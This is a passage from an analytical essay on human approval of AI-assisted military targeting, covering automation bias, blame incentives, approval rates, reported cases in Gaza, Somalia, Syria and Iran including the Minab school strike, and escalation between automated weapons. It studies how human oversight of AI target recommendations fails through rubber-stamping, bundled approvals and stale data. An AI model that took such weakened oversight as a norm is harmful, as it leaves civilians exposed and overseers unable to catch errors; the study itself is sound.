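Blame can change which targets an operator approves even when the operator's beliefs about those targets stay the same. If wrong approvals and wrong rejections bring equal blame, an operator who wants to minimize blame rejects any target that is more likely to be a mistake than not. If a wrong rejection brings four times as much blame as a wrong approval, the operator approves targets with up to an 80 percent chance of being a mistake. If a wrong approval brings four times as much blame as a wrong rejection, that limit falls to 20 percent.

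Operators who approve targets because of incentives look, from the outside, just like operators with automation bias. One way to tell the two apart is to ask them, in confidence, how sure they were. If they privately doubted the targets they approved, they were responding to incentives, and training them to be more sceptical will not help much. Automation bias is the problem when they sincerely believed a bad recommendation.

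Go/no-go operators face less pressure to agree with the machine than supervisors on the loop. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. A supervisor agrees with the machine by doing nothing, so both this attitude and the fear of overriding encourage agreement. A go/no-go operator has to act in order to kill but can reject a target by doing nothing, so the two pressures partly cancel. This advantage shrinks if superiors treat the software's list as the plan and ask operators to justify every departure from it. It also depends on which mistakes come to light. A launcher that an operator spared may fire the next day and reveal the mistake, but a wrongly approved truck may stay in the records as a launcher.

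A backlog gives reviewers another reason to agree with the machine. Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, expect people who cannot keep up to clear the queue by bundling many recommendations into one approval, deferring to the AI more than procedures allow, or changing the system's settings without permission, for example so that it shows them less information. Bundling is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because a human still approves everything. Hill and Gerras offer no experimental evidence for this. They conclude that weapons able to decide without humans are probably inevitable, but the same reasoning also supports having the AI propose fewer targets.

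In practice these causes combine. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and fatigue together explain the hurried reviews that journalists have reported there. Laboratory studies leave out nearly all this pressure. Participants did not risk their careers by misidentifying an aircraft, and the West Point cadets earned a very small course bonus just for completing the survey.

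### From the laboratory to a targeting staff

None of these experiments had a commander, analysts and a lawyer work on the same target. Defenders of existing practice can reasonably argue that such a team would do better than a student alone at a screen. Staff officers are trained for the job, can ask for another image, and know more about the area than participants knew about the eight pictures flashed in front of them. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and call for tests with experts.

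But some features of the experiments probably make people look more independent than they would be at work. In the nine-country, West Point and drone-strike studies, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. A go/no-go operator sees the software's answer first and may never form a separate one, so the software can anchor the operator's judgment more strongly. Participants also worked for minutes rather than months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Long experience of a good system may therefore make reviewers worse at catching its rare mistakes.

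Having several reviewers helps if they judge independently. Three people who each catch 40 percent of wrong proposals would then catch 78 percent together. If the second and third see that a colleague has already approved the target, and each catch only 10 percent of the remaining errors, the total falls to 51 percent. A lawyer's review can weaken in the same way, even if the lawyer is careful. If the system labels a truckload of pipe as a rocket launcher and the lawyer accepts the label as fact, the lawyer will correctly advise that a rocket launcher is a lawful target but miss the misidentification.

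Kahn and colleagues note that an organisation's standard procedures may also instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, as Patriot crews' training did. The fault then lies with whoever wrote the procedures, and testing individual operators would not reveal it. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams, which would be a better guide to how targeting staffs behave than another survey of individuals.

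### When agreeing is correct

Sometimes people should do what the machine recommends. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's manual tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely.

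How far this carries over to identifying targets depends on who is more accurate. Let *m* be the machine's chance of identifying an object correctly and *h* the reviewer's. If there are two equally likely answers, and the two make their mistakes independently, then when they disagree:

chance that the machine is right = *m*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

If a machine is right 95 percent of the time and a reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, the machine is right in 83 percent of their disagreements. A reviewer who overrode it whenever they disagreed would make identification less accurate. But if a new image makes the reviewer 99 percent accurate in a particular case, the machine is right in only 16 percent of disagreements. The reviewer is therefore useful mainly when they have information the software lacks.

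Even the first result does not justify a strike, because it leaves a 17 percent chance that the truck is harmless, which may be far too high for firing a missile at it. The reviewer can therefore be right to withhold approval even when the machine is better at identifying the object. A catapult launch offers no option to withhold approval, since the pilot is leaving the deck either way. The results of a launch are also visible within seconds, so the Navy knows how well the computer works.

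Better software can save lives even if it makes reviewers less careful. In the earlier example, the software made 100 wrong proposals in every 1,000, and the strong reviewer caught 80 and let 20 through. Suppose the software improves from 90 to 98 percent right, and the reviewer, now used to it being right, catches only 20 percent of its mistakes. The software then makes 20 wrong proposals in every 1,000, and the reviewer catches 4 and lets 16 through. An army could reasonably prefer this arrangement because it leads to slightly fewer wrong strikes, but it should not then describe the reviewer as the main safeguard.

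### What an approval rate can show

Critics often treat a very high approval rate as proof of rubber-stamping, meaning approval without a check that could have led to a rejection. The rate alone cannot prove this. Take three teams that each receive 1,000 proposals and approve 970:

| Team | Wrong proposals received | Wrong proposals rejected | Right proposals rejected | Wrong strikes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
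| Accurate software, careful reviewers | 20 | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Weaker software, lenient reviewers | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Weaker software, random rejections | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97 |

All three teams approve 97 percent of the targets, even though the first does its job well and the third's review makes practically no difference.

An overall approval rate can also hide uneven treatment. Amoroso and colleagues warn of selective adherence, in which people accept a system's advice when it confirms what they already believe. A reviewer could have an ordinary approval rate while questioning doubtful targets in one district and approving equally doubtful ones in a district they consider hostile.

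To learn whether reviewers are checking, someone has to compare how they treat right and wrong proposals. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual laboratory method of varying how trustworthy the system is and seeing whether people's reliance changes with it. A commander could do much the same in an exercise by planting false proposals, or by running a worse model for a day without telling the reviewers. If they still approved 97 percent, either they were not checking or they could not tell right proposals from wrong ones using what was on the screen.

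Outsiders usually don't even know how often reviewers reject the machine's recommendations. Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* notes that this is true of Israeli analysts and their targeting systems. A published rejection rate would be a start, but it would mean little without an independent count of how many approved targets were mistakes.

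## What is known of AI-assisted strikes in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Without published rejection rates, outsiders trying to learn how approval worked in Gaza, Somalia and Iran have to rely on official statements, a few documents and recordings, counts of civilian deaths, and insiders who spoke to reporters anonymously. A spokesperson can describe the rules reviewers are supposed to follow, but has an interest in making the practice sound careful. An anonymous officer knows what happened where they worked, but perhaps not how typical it was. Casualty counts rarely show who made which decisions.

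How much control the person approving a strike had depends on whether they could have learned enough to refuse it. The answer seems to differ between Gaza and Iran, and there is almost no evidence either way for Somalia.

### Gaza: six officers' account of Lavender

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searched for the same features in everyone else, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones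 every few months. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. A separate program, the Gospel, marks buildings.

According to the officers, intelligence staff first checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then let reviewers adopt Lavender's results without looking at the raw intelligence behind them. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, since the armed groups' fighters are men. That officer claimed to have "zero added value as a human".

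If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This estimate is rough because a sample of 300 has a margin of error of more than three percentage points either way. The army also did not bomb everyone on the list. The check tested for links to Hamas, a looser standard than being a fighter. The list grew and shrank with the army's definition of a Hamas operative. A broad definition included police officers and civil defence workers, so an error rate measured under one definition may not hold under another.

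Checking that the target is a man catches few of these mistakes. If 370 of the 3,700 were women and the reviewer removed them, 9.1 percent of the remaining names would still be wrong. The officers mentioned other kinds of mistakes, such as a man who shared a militant's name and nickname, or someone using a phone that a militant used to own. A reviewer can find those only by looking at the intelligence.

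Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. At ten minutes each it takes about 6,200 hours, which a hundred analysts could finish in just under eight working days. More staff and time would therefore have allowed a much better check, at least for suspected low-ranking militants who were at home and not about to attack anyone. This fits the officers' account of the pressure, in which one recalled superiors shouting at the staff to "bring us more targets". In the terms Amoroso and colleagues use, most of this time pressure was induced.

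Information could also go wrong after approval. Another program, which the army called "Where's Daddy?", alerted staff when a marked man entered his family's home, but the bombing could come hours later. Officers told Abraham of strikes that killed a family after the man had left, or when he had never been there. For low-ranking targets, the army also dropped its usual check on whom a strike had killed, so reviewers had little chance of learning from their mistakes.

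### Israel's reply, and what came out later

The Israeli military acknowledges the Gospel. In November 2023 its website described the program as a way to produce targets quickly, in which the machine makes a recommendation and a human analyst identifies the target. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, told an Israeli newspaper that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new machine produced 100 in a day. Abraham's earlier report, *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023), quotes both statements alongside anonymous sources, one of whom complained of having no time to examine a target in depth and of being "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

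The military told reporters that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It said that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that military directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

This dispute is partly about words, because a database can hold a score for each person in it. But a recording from before the war makes the denial harder to accept at face value. *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists* (The Guardian, 2024) describes the recording, a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He explained how his team had used machine learning to find unknown Hamas members by starting from known members, calculating features, ranking the results and choosing a threshold. He insisted that people made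 the decisions. He did not name Lavender, but the method closely resembles what the six officers described.

The claim about directives is harder to test, because it and the officers' account can both be true. An army's directives may require an independent examination even if its reviewers spend 20 seconds on each name. Logs of review times and rejections would show whether reviewers followed the directives, but the military has not released any.

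Later reporting supports part of Abraham's account. The officers had said the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. The New York Times, in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), found an order from 7 October 2023 that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed and maintained that it obeyed the law. The order makes the officers more credible in general, but the figures of 20 seconds and 10 percent still rest only on their testimony. The Guardian published the same testimony on the same day as Abraham, so it does not count as a second source.

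An account from another anonymous Israeli officer suggests that a reviewer with access to the evidence could catch a system's mistakes. Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025) report in an Associated Press investigation, *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise about tech's role*, that a system had flagged people as possible militants because of a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals". The officer opened it and found a list of high school students taking an exam. Nothing else in the files incriminated them, so he could reject the match.

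If the six officers are right, many reviewers in Gaza could have learned enough to refuse. Their own organisation held the raw intelligence, but they lacked the time to look at it and had not been told to. A reviewer who can reject targets but has no reason to open the file will rarely reject one, especially under the fatigue and pressure for output that RUSI describes.

Opening the file can help an operator catch a misread spreadsheet, but the raw data might not show that a phone changed hands last month. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows what share of Lavender's mistakes was of each kind.

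### Somalia: deaths before and after Maven

The main evidence for Somalia is a comparison of death counts; there is no equivalent of Abraham's six officers. Manson reports that Project Maven's computer vision reached Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces, in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The Intercept published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

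Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the analysis and gives the figures in the first three rows below. The last row follows from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
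| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Airwars compiles its record of strikes in Somalia from American and Somali news media, military statements, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Amnesty International, Somali Twitter, and documents it obtained through freedom of information requests, according to *Appendix A* (2023), an annex to a UCLA law school paper on these strikes. The annex counts 329 likely American airstrikes in the Airwars data, of which US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had claimed 245. Roughly a quarter therefore rest on other sources. Because sources often disagree about how many people died, Airwars records a minimum and a maximum for each event.

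Using the minimum is cautious but does not remove every bias. Journalists and human rights groups may have paid more attention to Somalia as the air campaign grew, and so documented a larger share of the deaths in the second period. Strikes in areas that al-Shabaab controls, where reporters can rarely go, may be missing from the data for both periods.

Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, but the minimum count was 79. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from more strikes and about 19 from more deaths per strike.

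The increase in deaths per strike is also uncertain. Based on the reported shares, about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and at least 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians. Even if the risk had not changed, a gap of that size would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The rise in the number of strikes is much too large to be due to chance, but it has several possible causes.

### What else changed in 2017

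In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Shabibi names all of these as contributing factors.

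These changes could explain the whole increase even if software played no part. A commander who needs less certainty and no longer has to ask a superior will approve more strikes and will probably make more mistakes per strike. The comparison is weaker still because the looser rules were in force for about nine of the 24 months in the "before" period and for all of the "after" period. A better test would leave out everything before March 2017, but then the "before" period would be only nine months long.

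Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) investigates cases of civilian deaths, including some from strikes on 16 October and 12 November 2017, during the nine months after the rules had loosened and before Maven arrived.

The faster tempo may be partly an effect of Maven rather than purely a rival explanation. One purpose of Maven was to find more targets and find them sooner. If it succeeded, it caused some of the additional strikes, and an analysis that corrected for the number of strikes would hide that part of its effect. Separating the two requires knowing which strikes began with an AI detection, and the military classifies this information. Shabibi concedes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

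Reports of Maven's early performance suggest it played a small role at first. Manson told Hendrix that analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the algorithms because the software flagged everything. Shabibi cites Manson's finding that the first Maven models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain, and sometimes below 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But if the analysts had largely switched the software off, it can't have caused many strikes during that time. Nobody has published when they switched it back on.

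The analysts who stopped using it are a rare example of reviewers rejecting a machine's output entirely. They could see that it was wrong because they had the same video and the mistakes were obvious. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones left for reviewers to catch are harder to see.

Shabibi also concludes, more defensibly, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate in Somalia. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali data neither support nor refute that claim, for the same reason that they cannot show that Maven caused the deaths.

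In 2019 AFRICOM claimed that it had killed no civilians in more than 100 strikes since 2017. The same day, Amnesty alleged that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians and injured eight (*AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). If the people approving strikes believed their own command's figure, they had no reason to become more careful. The public now knows less than it did then, because AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

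### One vehicle in Syria

Shabibi describes one strike in which Maven's role is known in some detail. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. A farm labourer named Barakat was three hundred metres away, going home from an olive press with two friends. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed the friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost an arm.

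The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The account of Maven's role comes from Manson's book. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, classes the evidence as press reporting only.

As far as anyone has reported, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but it did not identify who was inside. Talbert's triage trap concerns options that never reach the commander, but here the software added an option that would not otherwise have existed, when the commander had troops on the ground and very little time. Without the detection, the three men might have driven on unnoticed. A commander who sees a vehicle approaching or leaving a raid can reasonably fear that it carries fighters, and finding out would have meant watching it for longer or getting a closer look.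 The unreleased review might show whether there was time for either.

### Iran: 13,000 targets

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the first for which the Pentagon has openly advertised AI's contribution to targeting. Stanley testified to a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a second data platform had enabled American forces to hit "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks and to shorten targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, he gave a different figure, saying that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" across Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours.

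The two claims need not conflict, but Stanley defines neither. The seconds may refer to passing a finished target from one program or unit to another, as with the "digital target pass" in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. The hours may refer to coordinating the many commands that have a say in a strike. The person approving a strike could not check anything if the whole process from detection to order took seconds, but might have time to get a fresh image and talk to a lawyer if it took hours. Neither figure measures how long a human looked at each target.

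"Enabled" is also vague. It covers a target that Maven's algorithms found, one that analysts had listed years earlier and Maven merely displayed, and one for which Maven only suggested an aircraft. Stanley doesn't say how many of the 13,000 fall into each category.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the joint campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. O'Connor says the total reached 13,000 after one month, while the Central Command figure quoted earlier covers the 40 days to 9 April. The average was therefore between about 325 and 430 targets a day, depending on which period is correct.

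The high number of targets on the first day is weaker evidence of careless approval than it may seem, because planners had picked many of them long before. Checking 1,000 targets for two hours each would take 50 people one 40-hour week, and the military had far longer than that. Haste would be a greater danger later in the campaign, when the prepared list ran down and staff had to find new and moving targets each day. O'Connor reports that former officials believe the systems largely did what they were programmed to do and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". These are informed opinions from people outside the campaign.

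Stanley told the subcommittee that the question was no longer whether the technology works but how to extend it to more than three million users. His statement does not mention the deadliest known mistake of the war, which had happened eleven weeks earlier, on the first day, and involved a target that the military had had years to check.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, an American missile attack hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

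The published death tolls differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports an estimated 120 children killed. Albergotti gives more than 150 deaths. Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, gives 168. The lowest figure covers only children and the other two cover everyone, so the tolls may be closer than they look.

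The school stood in or right beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. American records listed the building as an Iranian naval facility, which it had once been. Albergotti, citing former officials and people familiar with the campaign, explains that such a compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select in advance from a list Central Command has compiled over decades. Military lawyers review the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If anyone had identified the building as a school, it would have come off the list. Much of this describes normal practice, so it doesn't prove what the reviewers did in this case.

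According to the Los Angeles Times report, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery they used was seven years old.

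The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. The problem extends beyond Iran. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

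The fact that the building was a school existed in at least four places outside the target record, or could have been inferred there:

| Where the warning lay | What stood between it and the person approving |
|---|---|
| The analyst's note from 2019 | The tool had no link to the target database |
| Newer satellite images, with added walls and a separate entrance | Somebody had to compare them with the older ones |
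| Public information, including Iranian business listings | Somebody had to search outside the military's own records |
| Database warnings that target intelligence was outdated | Senior commanders reportedly bypassed them |

The last row comes from CNN's reporting in July, as relayed by Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state outlet with a motive to present this in the worst light, and the warnings seem to have concerned targets in Iran generally. If the report is right, it changes the answer to who could have refused the strike. An official who knows that a target's record is out of date may not know that the building is a school, but does know enough to ask for a new picture before approving a strike. It is unknown whether the final approver saw any such warning.

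It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target and is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. The command reviewed its targets before the war, but that review may not have included vetting.

CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July, citing three sources, that the investigation of the Minab school strike had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off ordering the intelligence review that normally helps to explain such a strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings that same week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon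 Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect publication before 3 November.

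### Was AI to blame?

Many people first suspected that AI had picked the school. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources reject the suspicion, saying that the American military mostly uses AI to help identify unknown or moving targets, and that this target was fixed and long known. Both accounts could be accurate, because Maven may have ranked or displayed the compound on the day of the strike, long after a human mistake put it on the list.

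Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible as a claim about what software can do. Computers are well suited to the tedious work of comparing images for new walls, and a language model can search business listings for thousands of sites overnight. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag sites for human review.

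But the military already had capable software when it struck Minab. Reviewers could have asked for a computer-vision comparison of the site, which was the best tool for finding changes, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had. They said reviewers usually asked for one only after noticing an anomaly. A reviewer who saw nothing odd in a seven-year-old picture would have had no reason to ask.

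The finding that people made the original mistake does not clear the AI-assisted process as a whole. A system that lets a military strike the targets in a database faster also lets it strike the wrongly listed ones faster. As an illustration, if one entry in a thousand was actually a school, a clinic or a block of flats, a campaign that struck 500 targets would have a 61 percent chance of avoiding all of them, while one that struck 13,000 would hit 13 on average.

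### When every reviewer works from the same record

The evidence from Minab suggests that adding another approval step would do little, because several people had already looked at the building and all of them had started from the same entry. If a stale record gives each reviewer a 3 percent chance of noticing the problem, the chance that at least one of four independent reviewers will notice it is only about 11 percent. As in the earlier example of faulty data, a single reviewer with a fresh image would do far better.

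Old data can make a wrong target look unusually well supported. The label reads "naval facility", the coordinates match the label, and the picture shows a military compound because it dates from when the building belonged to one. An operator with plenty of time, no fear of blame and a healthy distrust of software would still find no discrepancy and would approve the target. Such an operator could refuse only by following a rule that treats old evidence as a reason for refusal, or by looking for more evidence outside the record. A queue of waiting proposals discourages refusing because evidence is old, and a go/no-go role gives the operator no way to look for more.

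The same thing has happened without AI. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that the databases meant to protect such buildings still listed the embassy at its old address. Staff had checked the target against those databases and found no problem.

A supervisor on the loop would have done no better in Minab with only the same record. With live video on a school day and the power to pause the attack, they might have seen children arriving and stopped it. That would have required a drone overhead and someone who thought to point its camera at a building everyone believed was a barracks. The military launches cruise missiles at coordinates from far away, normally without such a view.

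Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts. People in those posts would notice a new wall around a naval building and correct the building's entry in the target database. Maven lets a much smaller staff strike many more targets from that database, but people still have to keep it up to date.

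## How escalation can outrun human intervention

In Minab, several reviewers passed a target that should never have been on the list. But even a military that struck only the right targets could lose control of a war, because the fighting can grow larger or more intense than any leader intended. Strategists call this escalation, and automation could speed it up in two ways. Opposing automated systems could react to each other faster than people can stop them. Or people could approve each strike correctly while the strikes together push an opponent past a limit that nobody had asked the approvers to consider.

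### When automated systems react to each other

Suppose two navies face each other with uncrewed boats and drones, and each side's software answers an attack without waiting for orders. One drone fires, perhaps by mistake. The other side's system fires back, the first side's system answers, and this continues until people stop it. If an exchange means one action by each side, then:

exchanges before a halt = human delay ÷ (side A's response time + side B's response time)

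For example, if people need 10 minutes to halt the fighting, two systems that each take 30 seconds to respond will complete 10 exchanges in that time, and two that each take 3 seconds will complete 100.

A supervisor who acts within the veto window can stop one weapon, but ending the exchange takes longer. Somebody has to work out what is happening, reach a leader with the authority to stop it, and get the other side to stop too. A side that halts alone may take the next few attacks without responding. Operators also have poor information. Breaking Defense, reporting on a tabletop game about a South China Sea crisis between large uncrewed fleets, notes that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive even when the link works.

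The damage done in 10 exchanges depends on how each system scales its replies. If every action is 20 percent larger than the one before, the twentieth is about 32 times as large as the first, but if every action is 20 percent smaller, the twentieth is just over 1 percent of the first and the fighting dies down by itself. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when the systems are set to respond to each attack with a larger one.

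A human who must approve each strike slows the exchange even if only one side has one. If side B's operator takes five and a half minutes in place of the software's 30 seconds, the combined response time rises to six minutes, and fewer than two exchanges fit into the 10 minutes. This advantage of the go/no-go role mostly disappears if the operator approves quickly. If side B's software still takes 30 seconds and the operator adds only 20, there is time for seven exchanges.

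In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird describes two ways autonomous weapons could worsen a crisis. A government that fears losing its forces within minutes has a reason to strike first. And if one side reduces its attacks to make room for talks, the other side's software, programmed to exploit every tactical opening, may treat the lull as a chance to advance.

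No war is known to have escalated like this. It would take two forces in close contact, both with fast, loosely restricted weapons, and so far the best-documented automated weapons mostly shoot at incoming missiles and rockets. The arithmetic shows what could happen if both sides deployed fast, loosely restricted weapons, but not how likely they are to do so.

### The flash crash and its trading halts

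People who worry about this kind of escalation often compare it to the flash crash in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Paul Scharre titled one part of his 2018 book *Army of None* "Flash War". According to the joint report by the two federal market regulators, an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The futures fell by more than 5 percent in less than five minutes.

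An automatic rule at the exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for a while, and regulators later introduced trading halts for those too.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to think the problem through, but it worked because it interrupted the programs' reactions to each other and gave buyers a chance to return. A short automatic halt might therefore also help in a military exchange, even if it left no time for deliberation.

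The analogy with the market crash fails because two enemies have no authority above them that could impose a halt. The futures exchange could stop every trader at once because they all traded through it, but each enemy would have to trust the other to observe the pause and not use it to reload. Buyers also had a good reason to come back after the crash, since the companies were worth about as much as they had been that morning. After an exchange of fire, both sides would have fresh losses to retaliate for. Nor could anyone reverse a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades after the crash.

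### When every approval is sound

The second route to escalation does not require fast weapons or mistakes. Suppose an opponent has 12 radars that serve both its air defences and its nuclear early warning, and would take the loss of five as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. In one night, six go/no-go operators each receive a proposal to strike one of these radars. Each proposal correctly states that the radar is a military target, that no civilians are nearby, and that destroying it would protect friendly aircraft. All six operators are right to approve by the standards they have to apply. By morning the opponent has lost six radars, enough for it to believe that an attack on its nuclear forces has begun.

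None of the six operators knew about the other five. They were judging individual targets, but the danger came from the targets taken together, so better images, more time and no automation bias would not have changed their answers.

Laird gives a more concrete scenario, set around 2030, in which NATO is trying to expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltic states. NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO sees this as an ordinary part of a conventional campaign, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks. Moscow could therefore interpret the strikes as the first steps of an attempt to disarm it, and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still can. Laird takes the underlying argument from the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge. The argument applies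 equally to strikes by crewed aircraft, but automated strikes could cause the same losses in less time.

Keeping track of the total number of radars is the job of political leaders and the commander, which is a good reason not to blame the operator. But this division of responsibility protects against escalation only if leaders can revise their plan as fast as the strikes accumulate. If a campaign moved as fast as the one in Iran and leaders reviewed it only once a day, they would learn that it had gone too far several hundred strikes late. Such a delay would be more dangerous against Russia or China than it was against Iran, which has no nuclear weapons.

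Leaders also have to guess how much an opponent will tolerate before escalating. Opponents rarely announce their thresholds precisely, and sometimes do not know in advance how they will react. A running count of destroyed radars would help leaders only if they had some idea which number was dangerous.

### Why a yes or no cannot slow, bargain or signal

Keeping a conflict limited requires someone who can slow it, offer the other side terms and show restraint in a way the other side can recognise. An operator who can only approve or reject targets can do none of these things, even after realising that the campaign is going too far.

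Rejecting targets does not reliably slow the campaign. If an operator rejects a fifth of 100 proposals, 80 strikes go ahead, but a commander who wants 100 strikes can have the software propose 125. The operator also cannot postpone the proposals they don't reject.

The opponent also can't see a rejection, because a strike that an operator refused looks the same as one that nobody planned. Even if one operator refused everything for an hour, the opponent might conclude that the attacker was short of missiles. Showing restraint usually takes a visible pause along a whole front, perhaps with a public statement or a private message to explain it.

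Bargaining requires a conditional offer, such as "we will spare your remaining radars if you withdraw your submarines". The operator has no channel for making such an offer and no authority to honor it. An on-the-loop supervisor can at least hold fire over an area for a time, but cannot negotiate either. Only commanders and political leaders can negotiate, and an approval step at the bottom of the chain of command is no substitute for that.

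### Nuclear early warning

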